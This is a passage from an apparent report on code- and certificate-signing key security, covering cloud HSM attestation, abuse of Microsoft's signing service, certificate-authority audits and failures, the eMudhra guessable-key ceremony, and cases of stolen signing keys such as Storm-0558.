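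The customer can check these signatures to confirm that the HSM is genuine, that Google manages it and that the key cannot leave it unencrypted. The statement also identifies the matching public key, so a CA can compare that key with the one in a certificate request and confirm that the applicant's key meets the hardware rules. For Azure, Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* provides a program that does the checking.

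Not every cloud service offers key attestation. The PKI Consortium's *Remote key attestation*, an industry group's list, shows support in Google Cloud HSM and Azure Managed HSM but not in AWS KMS, AWS CloudHSM or the basic Azure Key Vault. CAs also differ in what they accept. In *Azure Key Vault HSM key attestation*, a developer reports that the CA Sectigo required attestation but listed only two types of device, neither a cloud service.

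Attestation provides evidence of where a key is held, but not of who can use it. An HSM would produce the same statement whether the customer required three approvals for each signature or had left the credential for using the key on a public website. The statement also doesn't show that the key is hard to guess, because a genuine HSM with a faulty random number generator could produce a predictable key. If the customer made the key elsewhere, the statement shows that it was imported but not whether other copies exist.

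Attestation also doesn't prove that the right person has the key. In April 2026, an attacker broke into the computer of a support analyst at the certificate authority DigiCert and obtained codes for pending certificate orders. According to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*, a code and an approved order were enough to obtain a certificate. An attacker could have used such a code to get a certificate for a key in a secure HSM. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, as Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident* reports.

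### Fox Tempest and Microsoft's signing service

Microsoft Artifact Signing, called Trusted Signing until recently, handles the certificate as well as the key. A developer first proves their identity to Microsoft. For each release, the developer logs in to an Azure account, and a signing tool sends a request that specifies the account and the certificate. Microsoft checks the account's permissions, signs with a key it holds, and records the request in a log the developer can see. The developer has to trust Microsoft even if its staff cannot extract the key, because Microsoft could issue another certificate in the developer's name.

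Each certificate lasts 72 hours, and the service issues a new one every day. A timestamp keeps properly signed software valid after its certificate expires. The short life makes revocation more precise. If someone hijacks a developer's account for one day, Microsoft can revoke that day's certificate without affecting releases from the rest of the year.

Criminals abused the service anyway. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that had sold signatures on malware since at least May 2025. It created hundreds of Azure accounts, very likely using stolen identities from the United States and Canada, and obtained more than 1,000 certificates. Customers paid $5,000 to $9,000, and those who paid more waited less. One customer, the ransomware group Vanilla Tempest, used the group to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers and bought advertisements that led people to them. Microsoft's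 *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) says attacks using the group's service infected thousands of machines.

Microsoft closed fraudulent accounts and revoked over 1,000 certificates. In May 2026 it announced a lawsuit, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. It also tightened its identity checks. The group had already adapted in February by giving customers ready-made virtual machines for signing. After the new measures, it tried to move to another company's signing service.

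The criminals obtained genuine accounts because the identity check failed. Nobody stole a key, so better HSMs would not have helped. Short-lived certificates were a weak defence because a fraudulent account received another certificate the next day. Since one account could receive many certificates, the number of false identities was probably far below 1,000. Microsoft began tracking the group in September 2025, about four months after it started, and the service ran for roughly a year before the lawsuit.

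Chipmakers could not easily adopt the 72-hour certificates for firmware, because boot code in ROM generally has no trusted clock. They could adopt the identity checks more easily, because they know their own staff and do not have to sign for strangers.

### The case for and against cloud custody

Cloud providers can probably maintain HSMs better than most of their customers. AWS replaces failed HSMs automatically. Google works with the manufacturer on updates and can switch off a faulty function across its HSMs while it waits for a fix. Cloud custody also separates duties that a small company might give to one person. At IBM, the signing server's administrator could alter the logs. In a cloud service, the provider writes the logs, though a customer's administrator may still be able to turn off optional logging.

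Supporters of cloud key storage can document the hardware certificates, the service's design and, if attestation is available, where a particular key is held. The evidence that a provider's staff cannot misuse keys is weaker, because it comes mainly from the providers themselves. Providers are also attractive targets. In the Storm-0558 attack, for example, hackers stole Microsoft's key for consumer accounts.

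Critics can point to evidence that cloud hardware security modules (HSMs) come from few suppliers. The PKI Consortium lists the chip company Marvell as the supplier of the HSMs behind Google Cloud HSM, AWS CloudHSM and Azure Managed HSM, so one flaw could affect all three. These HSMs also depend on a firmware-signing key. Google's devices accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and AWS says it has no access to the key that signs its HSMs' firmware. A cloud provider therefore cannot install altered firmware on its own, but a thief with the manufacturer's key and help from inside a provider might be able to. The providers' documents do not explain how the manufacturer guards that key.

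The legal risk is harder to assess. All three providers are American, and the US CLOUD Act lets the authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. Fortanix, which sells external key systems, argues that keeping keys outside AWS protects against such demands. Microsoft says external keys are for customers whose regulations or contracts require them, and do not improve security in general. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, and the debate is mostly about keys that encrypt data rather than sign code. Nobody appears to have documented a government forcing a cloud provider to sign code with a customer's key, but such an order might well be secret. A foreign government asked to rely on a governance key in an American cloud would have reason to worry about such an order.

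## What audits of certificate authorities have caught and missed

Certificate authorities (CAs) must have outside auditors examine how they guard and use their keys, and must publish the results every year. These audits are the best available evidence of how much an auditor can learn about whether a signing key is safe. Most of them concern website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. Someone with a false certificate can impersonate the site.

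### Who requires the audits and what they cover

Microsoft, Apple, Google and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) each run a root programme to decide which CAs their products trust. Microsoft has required audits since 2001, and Mozilla began reviewing audits in public in 2004, according to Sleevi's *Whats Wrong With the Ecosystem*.

A certificate authority (CA) hires and pays its own auditor. Mozilla requires an audit at least once a year, with no gaps between audit periods, from the day the CA generates a key until Firefox stops trusting that key. The report is due within three months of the end of each period, so a fault from the first week may be 15 months old when the report appears.

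Auditors often check only a small sample of a CA's work, and they draw it from evidence the CA supplies. Suppose one certificate in 10,000 is faulty. An auditor who examines 100 at random has a 1% chance of seeing a faulty one. CAs must also check at least 3% of their own certificates every quarter. If a CA issued a million certificates in the quarter, a 3% sample would have a 95% chance of including a faulty one, but the checker would still have to recognise the fault.

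### WebTrust and ETSI

The accounting profession runs WebTrust. The CA's managers sign a statement that they have met the WebTrust criteria, and a licensed accounting firm tests that statement. The firm offers "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. In eMudhra's *Independent Assurance Report*, which covers a key ceremony in February 2024, the auditor reviewed the script, watched the whole procedure and concluded that management's statement was fair "in all material respects". The auditor's opinion covered only the one criterion being tested.

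A WebTrust auditor who cannot fully agree with management's statement has three options. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the statement except for a named problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the controls did not work effectively. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any opinion. Mozilla's *CA/Audit Statements* describes these options for cases where the auditor could not examine everything. A CA that receives any of the three may not display the WebTrust seal.

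The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes the rules for the other audit regime, in which auditors check the CA directly against a standard.

| | WebTrust | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Management's statement about the CA | The CA's conformity with the standard |
| Who carries out the audit | An accounting firm with a WebTrust licence | An accredited certification body |
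| What happens after a serious finding | The public report can carry a qualified or adverse opinion | The auditor withholds the public letter until the CA fixes the problem |
| Where the details go | Partly into the public report | Into a confidential report for the CA |

The ETSI approach puts pressure on a CA to fix problems but gives outsiders little information about them. In *Misissuance and BR Audit Statements*, Thayer (2018), then at Mozilla, asked how a CA with a critical fault could still show an unbroken series of clean audit letters. Clemens Wanko, replying for ETSI's committee and its auditors' association, said that auditors do examine how a CA handles incidents, including those in Mozilla's public tracker, but that publishing weak points would be unwise. Thayer answered that once a CA has fixed a flaw, disclosing it helps other CAs and the people who rely on them.

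### What auditors caught

Some WebTrust reports disclosed problems openly. Deloitte's 2018 report on the Canadian-American CA Entrust, which Thayer praised, included two of the three problems that the public tracker had recorded. He also praised a qualified report by Ernst & Young's Danish office on the Nordic company Telia. Auditors gave several other CAs qualified opinions for failing to respond within 24 hours to reports of faulty certificates.

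Mozilla's tracker includes an audit of the Spanish CA Camerfirma that found problems outsiders could hardly have discovered. Three of the first five findings were already public: faulty certificates, slow investigations and late revocations. The other two were that Camerfirma had no adequate way of keeping up with rule changes and no evidence that it had done its quarterly self-checks.

Browsers rarely remove a CA over a qualified audit opinion. The CA usually fixes the problem, and an auditor may return to confirm the fix. Mozilla can demand an extra audit at the CA's expense and insist on a new auditor. Camerfirma remained in Chrome until 2021, when Google removed it after a long series of incidents.

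Auditors also missed problems that anyone could have looked up. In 2018, Ernst & Young gave the CA Comodo clean reports for a period in which the tracker recorded several kinds of wrongly issued certificates. Comodo later admitted it had not given the auditor evidence of these incidents, and said it had not meant to mislead. Thayer argued that CAs should disclose such incidents, but auditors should find them anyway.

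### DigiNotar and the case for public logs

The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar held an ETSI certification from PricewaterhouseCoopers when an intruder took over its systems in the summer of 2011 and issued more than 500 false certificates. Investigators later found servers with outdated software and no antivirus protection. Attackers used the access to spy on Iranian dissidents, according to Unmitigated Risk's *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal*.

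DigiNotar noticed the break-in but kept it from the public. The break-in became known in August, when a Chrome user in Iran got a warning about a false Google certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that could certify Google's sites, and the false certificate did not match it. *Authcoin* (2016) notes that most browsers then removed DigiNotar's root certificate and the company went bankrupt.

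The built-in list protected few sites besides Google's. Google's engineers therefore developed Certificate Transparency, which makes certificates public so that any site's owner can look for false ones. Ferry and Valadon (2026) describe its logs as tamper-proof and append-only, meaning that nobody can quietly change or remove an entry. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends its contents to several public logs.
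2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks them.
5. Site owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

Each log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, which outsiders have already recorded. Proving that a log of a billion certificates includes a particular one takes only 30 hashes.

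### Symantec's partners

In September 2015, Google found a certificate for google.com in the Certificate Transparency logs that it had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest CAs, had issued it as a test. Symantec first admitted to 23 such test certificates, but further searches found more than 2,600 in total, most of them for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

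In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find more Symantec certificates that looked suspicious. Those certificates led to four outside companies that Symantec had allowed to approve certificates on its behalf. Google concluded that Symantec had not supervised the companies properly and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 were wrongly issued. Both numbers could be right, because Google counted certificates whose checks it could no longer trust and Symantec counted proven errors.

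Auditors had examined Symantec and at least some of these partners for years without ending the practice. A sample of records can look complete even if the company that produced them never made the checks. Chrome phased out its trust in Symantec's certificates by October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert.

### WoSign's false dates

The Chinese CA WoSign deceived the root programmes. From the start of 2016, browsers banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function. WoSign kept issuing them and backdated them to 2015. It also bought another CA, StartCom, without telling the root programmes, although their rules required it to.

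Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office audited WoSign and failed to report several problems that Mozilla thought it should have found. Mozilla's staff and outside researchers uncovered the false dates and the purchase in 2016, and the main browsers stopped trusting both CAs. According to Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance*, Mozilla also refuses audits from that office, the only one on its list of disqualified auditors.

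### Entrust and later removals

Entrust had a better record than most. Deloitte's report was frank, and *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, found that Entrust had itself disclosed six of its eight known incidents by early 2019. No CA in the study had disclosed a higher share.

In 2024, Entrust was slow to revoke more than 26,000 faulty certificates, a figure from an essay summarised on the developer site daily.dev. The error was formal and did not let anyone impersonate a website, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within days. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of failures and broken promises, all visible in public incident reports. Mozilla followed, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, Comodo's successor. Entrust's annual audits had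 not prevented these failures, although its auditor had reported some of the early problems.

In 2025, Google stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary for similar reasons. In October 2026, an outside researcher reported that eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys were easy to guess. Google blocked them without having to update the browser, according to its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

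Chrome then restricted eMudhra's remaining root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* sets a cut-off based on each certificate's earliest timestamp in the public logs. A CA could not evade this rule by backdating certificates, as WoSign did, because the logs supply the timestamps.

None of these five cases came to light through an auditor's report. Certificate Transparency directly exposed Symantec, a browser check exposed DigiNotar, and outside researchers and root programme staff did most of the investigating of WoSign and eMudhra. Entrust's failures accumulated in public incident reports.

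### Who finds the problems

When a CA breaks a rule, it must publish an incident report in Mozilla's tracker, Bugzilla, explaining the cause and the planned fix. Anyone can question the CA about the report. Two studies have used these reports to count incidents by who discovered them.

Serrano and colleagues read more than 1,300 entries and other public records. They kept 379 incidents in which the evidence showed that a CA or auditor was at fault, nearly all from 2008 to early 2019. CAs had reported 67 of them, or 18%. They had reported three of the 11 break-ins at CAs or their partners, but none of the 12 cases of rogue certificates. Another 25 incidents involved late, missing or misleading audit reports, and in seven of the 379 the auditor was the main offender. The researchers recorded whether the CA reported each incident, but did not count how many the auditors found.

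*Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, covers a larger set of 1,690 Bugzilla incidents from 2014 to 2025. It reports that root programmes found 52% of them, automated outside tools 14%, and CAs themselves 9%. The post gives no figure for auditors, but even if they found all the remaining 25%, that would be about half as many as the root programmes found. The author is building a company that sells compliance software, so he has an interest in showing that CAs monitor themselves badly.

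The count also gives a late document the same weight as a stolen key. By 2025, 60% of incidents were failures of governance, such as missed deadlines and breaches of a CA's own policy. Root programmes will notice when an expected document does not arrive. CAs and their auditors therefore miss many breaches of the rules, as the figures show, but the figures are weaker evidence about who would notice a badly guarded key.

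One determined outsider can find faults at many CAs. In 2024, about ten CAs published incidents after receiving reports from the same email address, according to a podcast by Sectigo. But outsiders mostly see certificates, and many faults inside a CA leave no trace in them. In 2026, the CA Certainly disclosed a fault that nobody could have discovered by looking at its certificates. Overloaded software had lost log entries for 5,868 certificates, all but one of them from a load test.

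### What auditors say in reply

Auditors do not promise to find every fault. Some audits examine controls on a single day and others cover a period, but both rely on samples and on evidence from management. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what the auditor undertakes to do. The Journal of Accountancy warned about this gap in 1999, when WebTrust seals were new and shoppers might have mistaken them for a guarantee of the goods on sale.

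Incident counts also understate the deterrent effect of audits. A CA that repairs a safe or removes a former employee's access before the auditor arrives produces no incident to count. Under ETSI, faults that the auditor finds and the CA fixes may never become public. Without audits, a root programme would have little independent evidence that a CA's HSMs and safes exist, because the programme's own staff rarely visit.

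The criticism of auditors' incentives is harder to answer. Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* argues that an auditor who presses a client too hard risks losing the contract, while the harm from any problem the auditor misses falls on the public. Many auditors are also trained to confirm that a company follows its documented procedures rather than to search for security flaws.

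For audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, Mozilla will require each CA that issues website certificates trusted by Firefox to obtain a detailed report on its controls, including what the auditor tested, how, and with what result. The report can stay confidential, but the CA must give it to Mozilla within 30 days of a request. Writing for Mozilla in *MRSP 3.1*, Wilson (2026) explained that standard reports often lack this detail. In the same discussion, Aaron Gable worried that the new reports could substantially raise CAs' costs, though he expected the industry to benefit from more detailed audits.

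### Why the system works better for CAs than for chipmakers

Root programmes can enforce their rules because few customers will buy certificates that browsers reject. They can also act against CAs that have done nothing wrong. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting every CA key of one common elliptic-curve type from 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Affected websites will need new certificates, or Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning.

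Browsers' power to withdraw trust from a certificate authority (CA) depends on a small number of people. Mozilla's staff took part in 79% of incident discussions in 2017 but only 8% in 2025, when Chrome's staff took part in 18%, according to Unmitigated Risk. Microsoft's programme trusts more root certificates than any other, yet its staff made no recorded comment on governance in any of the 1,690 cases. Browsers can also be slow to act. In the 16 cases where they withdrew trust from a CA, the median time from the first recorded incident to the withdrawal was 3.2 years.

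No equivalent public audit regime appears to cover the keys that chipmakers use to sign firmware. CPA Canada's *WebTrust for Certification Authorities Principles and Criteria* lists frameworks for website, email and code-signing certificates, among others, but none for firmware keys. According to the accounting firm BDO, the organisations that need a WebTrust audit are publicly trusted CAs, and cloud providers and governments that offer certificate services. A chipmaker could voluntarily pay for a similar audit, or large customers could demand one by contract, but neither the chipmaker nor its customers would have to publish the result.

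Chipmakers also lack an outside enforcer. A browser can stop trusting a CA overnight, but a chip's buyer generally cannot remove the maker's key from its fuses and still receive working firmware. Chips also generally don't require firmware to appear in a public log, so researchers have no complete list of what a chipmaker has signed. The methods that exposed Symantec would therefore be of little use against a chipmaker that misused its key.

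## The eMudhra key ceremony that produced guessable keys

On 30 April 2025, the Indian certificate authority (CA) eMudhra held a key ceremony for new intermediate keys. Eight of the secret keys it put into use were numbers below 256, and one was 4. Anyone could compute these keys from the public certificates in under a second, yet nobody reported the problem for more than 17 months. eMudhra had used an HSM, followed a script and passed its audits.

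### What happened at the ceremony

Some of eMudhra's customers wanted their certificates issued from data centres in the United States or Europe. The new keys therefore had to leave the HSM that generated them, which called for key wrapping. Two statements from eMudhra, both of which Hochstein (2026) quotes in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, give this sequence:

1. The HSM generated a sound key for each new intermediate CA.
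2. The ceremony script wrapped each key, unwrapped it and imported it back into the HSM, to rehearse the export. eMudhra had approved this departure from its usual procedure.
3. The HSM then held two keys with the same label for each CA. The re-imported keys should have been exact copies, but they were different and weak.
4. Staff made the certificate requests from the re-imported keys by mistake, and eMudhra signed them.
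5. eMudhra sent the same requests to Sectigo, another CA. In May 2025, Sectigo signed a second certificate for each of the eight weak keys.

It is still unclear how the copies went wrong. A random 384-bit number would be below 256 about once in 10¹¹³ tries, so chance cannot explain it. One guess is that some step kept one byte of each sound key and replaced the rest with zeros, which would fit the lack of an obvious pattern in the eight values. In its first statement, eMudhra blamed a flaw in the script's code, which it was still examining.

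Hochstein points out that a security requirement and a test both contributed to the failure. The customers wanted their keys in particular countries for security, and eMudhra was rehearsing the export to avoid mistakes later. But it rehearsed with the keys it meant to use. The same fault would have done no harm if it had used throwaway keys.

### Why a small key is easy to find

The weak keys are elliptic-curve keys. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. The secret key is a number d, and the public key is the point d × G, which is d copies of G added together.

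For example, on the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 mod 17 with G = (5, 1), the next multiples of G are 2G = (6, 3), 3G = (10, 6) and 4G = (3, 1). Someone who sees the public key (3, 1) can list the multiples until one matches, and so learn that the secret key is 4.

Each weak key was 47 zero bytes followed by one other byte, so this search takes at most 255 steps. It doesn't work on a properly made key for the curve eMudhra used, because there are more than 10¹¹⁵ possible secret numbers. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight weak keys on a laptop. Otto (2026) reports in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* that an AI agent later did the same from a single prompt.

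As Helme explains, 4 × G is a valid point on the curve, so a weak key passes every check of a certificate's format. Keeping the private key in an HSM did not protect it, because an attacker could guess the key without access to the copy inside.

### Witnesses and auditors

The statements Hochstein quotes mention "participants" without identifying them, so it is unclear whether any outsider watched. The rules may not have required an auditor. Two of the eight weak keys were for code signing, and the CA/Browser Forum's code-signing rules recommend but do not require a witness or a video for intermediate keys that the CA or an affiliate operates. The other six were for website certificates, which have separate rules.

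According to eMudhra's assurance report, an outside auditor, Digital Age Strategies, watched the February 2024 ceremony that produced ten root keys. One of those roots later signed the six weak website intermediates. An auditor working the same way in April 2025 might well have missed the fault, because it was in the script's code and could have occurred even if staff followed every step correctly.

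eMudhra said that the weak keys also got through two independent audits, as Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. Greig does not name the auditors or describe what they examined. Two is about the number one would expect from routine annual audits over 18 months. Neither auditor needed access to eMudhra's safes or HSMs to find this fault, since the certificates were public.

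### Three missed opportunities

The first came within days. CAs must enter new intermediate certificates in a shared database, the CCADB, within a week, but eMudhra was late entering 24 certificates from the April ceremony. eMudhra explained in Mozilla's *eMudhra: Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates In CCADB* (2025) that a second employee's compliance review had overrun the planned two days. That review evidently did not include a test of the keys.

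A stronger warning followed on 29 May 2025, when eMudhra published revocation lists for the six website intermediates. Each list should carry a signature that matches the CA's certificate, but none of the six did. Sectigo noticed and emailed eMudhra on 3 June. An email filter quarantined the message, and eMudhra fixed the lists only after a second email. In Mozilla's *eMudhra: Invalid CRL signatures* (2025), eMudhra said its staff had selected the wrong keys by hand.

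Because the two sets of keys had identical labels, staff may have signed the lists with the original, sound keys, which did not match the certificates made from the weak ones. If so, eMudhra "corrected" the lists by switching to the weak keys. This is an inference, though Mozilla's later file on the weak keys links to the earlier report. eMudhra promised an automatic check that each list matches its certificate, but a list signed with a weak key would pass.

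The third opportunity came in November 2025, when Chrome's staff reviewed eMudhra's records while considering one of its roots. According to Mozilla's tracker, they found certificates from 2024 that eMudhra had disclosed late. The review concerned paperwork, although the weak keys had been public for about six months by then.

### Discovery and response

A researcher known only as Wayne reported the weak keys on 17 October 2026. To prove the claim, Wayne used all eight keys to sign a short text that began "We have a problem here". Anyone could check the signatures against the certificates, so browsers did not need eMudhra's confirmation before they acted.

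| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 18:05 | Chrome's team receives the report |
| 17 October, 19:45 | Chrome has a block on the six website intermediates in place |
| 17 October, 20:06 | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 | Mozilla finishes blocking the intermediates in Firefox |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them; makers of other software receive a private warning |
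| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Google and Mozilla announce the problem |
| 22 October | eMudhra says it will stop selling website certificates |
| 30 October | News that KPMG will review the incident |
| 16 November | Chrome's cut-off for new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root |

Chrome took 100 minutes to respond and Firefox just under three hours, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Neither browser needed an update or a restart. A chipmaker whose key hashes are in fuses could not respond this way.

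Sectigo's second certificates made the response harder, because software that trusted Sectigo would accept the weak keys even if its maker had removed eMudhra's root. Google avoided this problem by blocking the public keys themselves, which blocks every certificate containing them. Sectigo had accepted eMudhra's requests without noticing the weak keys, although it could have detected them from the requests alone.

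Mozilla also removed the affected eMudhra root from the list of trusted certificates that much other software copies. Jackson, a Mozilla engineer, warned in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that this would make some servers unreachable for users of that software until the servers changed certificates. Users reported that two Indian government websites no longer loaded, and Mozilla filed both reports under the incident.

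### Software that stayed exposed

Chrome's team found no website certificate from the six intermediates in the Certificate Transparency logs before the block. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, so a forged one would have had to appear in the logs to work in Chrome. Finding none is good evidence that nobody used the keys against Chrome users with ordinary settings.

It is much weaker evidence about other software. Helme notes that command-line tools and programming languages such as curl, Python and Java usually trust a list of roots on disk and don't check revocation or the logs by default. An attacker who could intercept a connection could have used a forged certificate to send such a program a malicious download. Build servers are especially attractive targets because they fetch code automatically and may hold signing credentials.

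The makers of this software had to block the keys in new releases. The team behind the programming language Go issued its release on 20 October, on a fast track reserved for flaws under active attack or threats to the wider ecosystem. It did not name eMudhra or explain which reason applied. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) also lists patches for Ubuntu, Python and Rust, but fixes for some other software were still pending. Old devices and forgotten servers may never get a patch, and eMudhra's own certificates for the weak keys were not due to expire until April 2040.

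The two code-signing intermediates are the closest parallel to firmware signing. Chrome did not need to block them, because it never accepts a code-signing intermediate for a website. But India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that an attacker could use weak keys to make malware appear to come from a trusted publisher. Code-signing certificates do not have to appear in public logs, so nobody can use the logs to rule this out. CERT-In said it had seen no malicious use as of 21 October.

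### eMudhra's exit and the open questions

eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to withdraw voluntarily from the global business in website certificates. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, told the public that this business brought in only 1% of revenue, and blamed compliance costs, free competitors and "social media amplification". The company's shares fell 40% in two days. Srinivasan also stressed that eMudhra had revoked the certificates within 14 hours and that there had been no data breach. That may be true, but an attacker had no need to break into eMudhra to obtain the keys.

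The withdrawal left open whether eMudhra's other keys were safe. In November, the Chrome Root Program said that eMudhra had not answered questions about its key handling convincingly enough to show that the risk was limited to the known weak keys, so Chrome restricted the remaining root. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that eight more CAs had been revoked and that Microsoft had withdrawn trust. A CA can revoke certificates as a precaution, so these revocations alone do not prove that more keys were weak.

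Two investigations may explain more. According to The New Indian Express' *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (2026), India's IT ministry set up a special team and described the impact in India as very limited. eMudhra appointed KPMG as an independent reviewer, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026). Neither investigation appears to have published findings yet. Mozilla's official incident file, *eMudhra: Private key compromise of Intermediate Certificates* (2026), was still open on 10 November.

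Nobody knows whether anyone found the keys before Wayne. It is also unclear from eMudhra's accounts how far the company used them. It said that none of the eight intermediates had issued certificates to customers, but in its first statement in Mozilla's tracker it said that one of the CAs meant for export had gone into production. Both could be true if that CA was not one of the eight, or if it was running but had not yet issued anything.

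### Cheap checks that would have caught it

The simplest check would have been to compare public keys. When the HSM generated each sound key, staff could have recorded a hash of its public key. Before signing the certificate, they could have hashed the public key in the request and compared the two hashes, which would have differed for all eight CAs. This check works whatever caused the mix-up and gives a witness something useful to verify.

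The rehearsal also needed a pass-or-fail test. Staff could have signed a message with each re-imported key and checked the signature with the original public key. Only a true copy would have passed, so the test would have caught every weak key. Labelling the rehearsal keys differently, or deleting them afterwards, would have made it harder to certify the wrong ones.

Anyone with the certificates could have searched for small secret keys. Trying the first million multiples of G would take a laptop a few minutes at most, so eMudhra, Sectigo, the auditors and the browser makers could all have run this test. However, it finds only very small numbers, so it would have missed ROCA, a flaw in certified chips that produced RSA keys with a hidden pattern.

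A single case cannot show how often ceremonies produce bad keys. This one was discovered because CAs publish their certificates and because the error was so extreme. A key with 60 unpredictable bits instead of 384 would also be unsafe against a well-funded attacker, but Wayne's kind of search would probably not have found it. The case shows that a fatal error can go uncaught despite an HSM, a script and two audits. Firmware keys can be tested the same way, since a chipmaker's public keys are often distributed with its firmware, but a chipmaker has no duty to tell anyone if the test finds a weak key.

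## Case reports of stolen and misused signing keys

In five of the six cases below, attackers obtained a copy of a key that was sound, unlike eMudhra's. In the sixth, SolarWinds, they altered code before the company signed it. All but two of the keys signed code. Microsoft's signed logins, and Keystone's let a device prove it was genuine. These two belong here because a thief who copies such a key can also impersonate its owner.

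| Case | Where the key was | How attackers got or used it | Time before discovery | What it allowed | Could the owner revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, sabotage malware (2010) | Unknown, at two Taiwanese chip companies | Theft by an unknown route | About five months after the first known use | Malware posing as genuine Windows drivers | Yes |
| SolarWinds, network software (2020) | At SolarWinds; no known theft | Malware on the build server altered code before signing | Almost nine months after the first bad release | A hidden way into customers' networks | Yes, after re-signing good releases |
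| NVIDIA driver certificates (2022) | Among files on internal systems | A gang copied and published them | The gang announced it | Malware posing as NVIDIA software | Only partly, because some Windows checks ignore revocation |
| MSI firmware keys (2023) | In source code | A gang copied and published them | The gang announced it | Altered firmware that passes Boot Guard | Not on machines already sold |
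| Storm-0558, Microsoft login key (2023) | Probably outside an HSM | Theft by an unknown route | About a month after the first known use | Forged logins to email accounts | Yes, within days |
| Keystone wallet key (2026) | Undisclosed, with a copy in each wallet | A flaw in a tool on the company's website | Unknown | Counterfeit wallets that pass the check | Not on devices already made |

### Microsoft's seven-year-old key

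When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, a Microsoft server issues a token, a short signed file that identifies the user. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the signing key can therefore make a token for any user without knowing that user's password.

In May and June 2023, hackers used such a key to read the email of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

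Besides the theft itself, two mistakes made the attack possible. The first was that the key was still active after March 2021, when Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It replaced such keys manually and infrequently, and stopped altogether after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic alert for the age of active keys.

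The second mistake was that the signature check accepted a consumer key for business email. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that in 2018 the company began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place. Its software library checked that a signature was valid but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When the mail system's developers switched it to the shared list in 2022, they wrongly assumed that the library checked both. The hackers could therefore use the stolen key to open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

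Nobody has established how the hackers got Microsoft's signing key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider copied the key when it was created and that a quantum computer broke the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced a probable explanation. By this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory, which contained the key. Staff then moved the dump to an internet-connected network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account.

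Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November but did not correct its public account until March 2024. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, judged that the crash-dump theory had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible". Microsoft still thinks an operational error let the key out of the signing system.

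The hackers were inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. They got in through an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought the year before, and they had probably compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. But Microsoft had no direct evidence linking this intrusion to the theft of the key, and it no longer had logs that could show whether they were connected. The theft could have happened at any time from 2016 to 2023. The board considered not knowing how the key was stolen worse than the theft itself, because Microsoft could not tell whether it had fixed the weakness. It was also unclear whether the hackers had taken other keys.

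The State Department discovered the attack because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of access to each mailbox. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual entries in the log, and the alert went off in mid-June. Few if any other victims had this log. Microsoft could not supply past entries to customers without the licence because it had not collected them.

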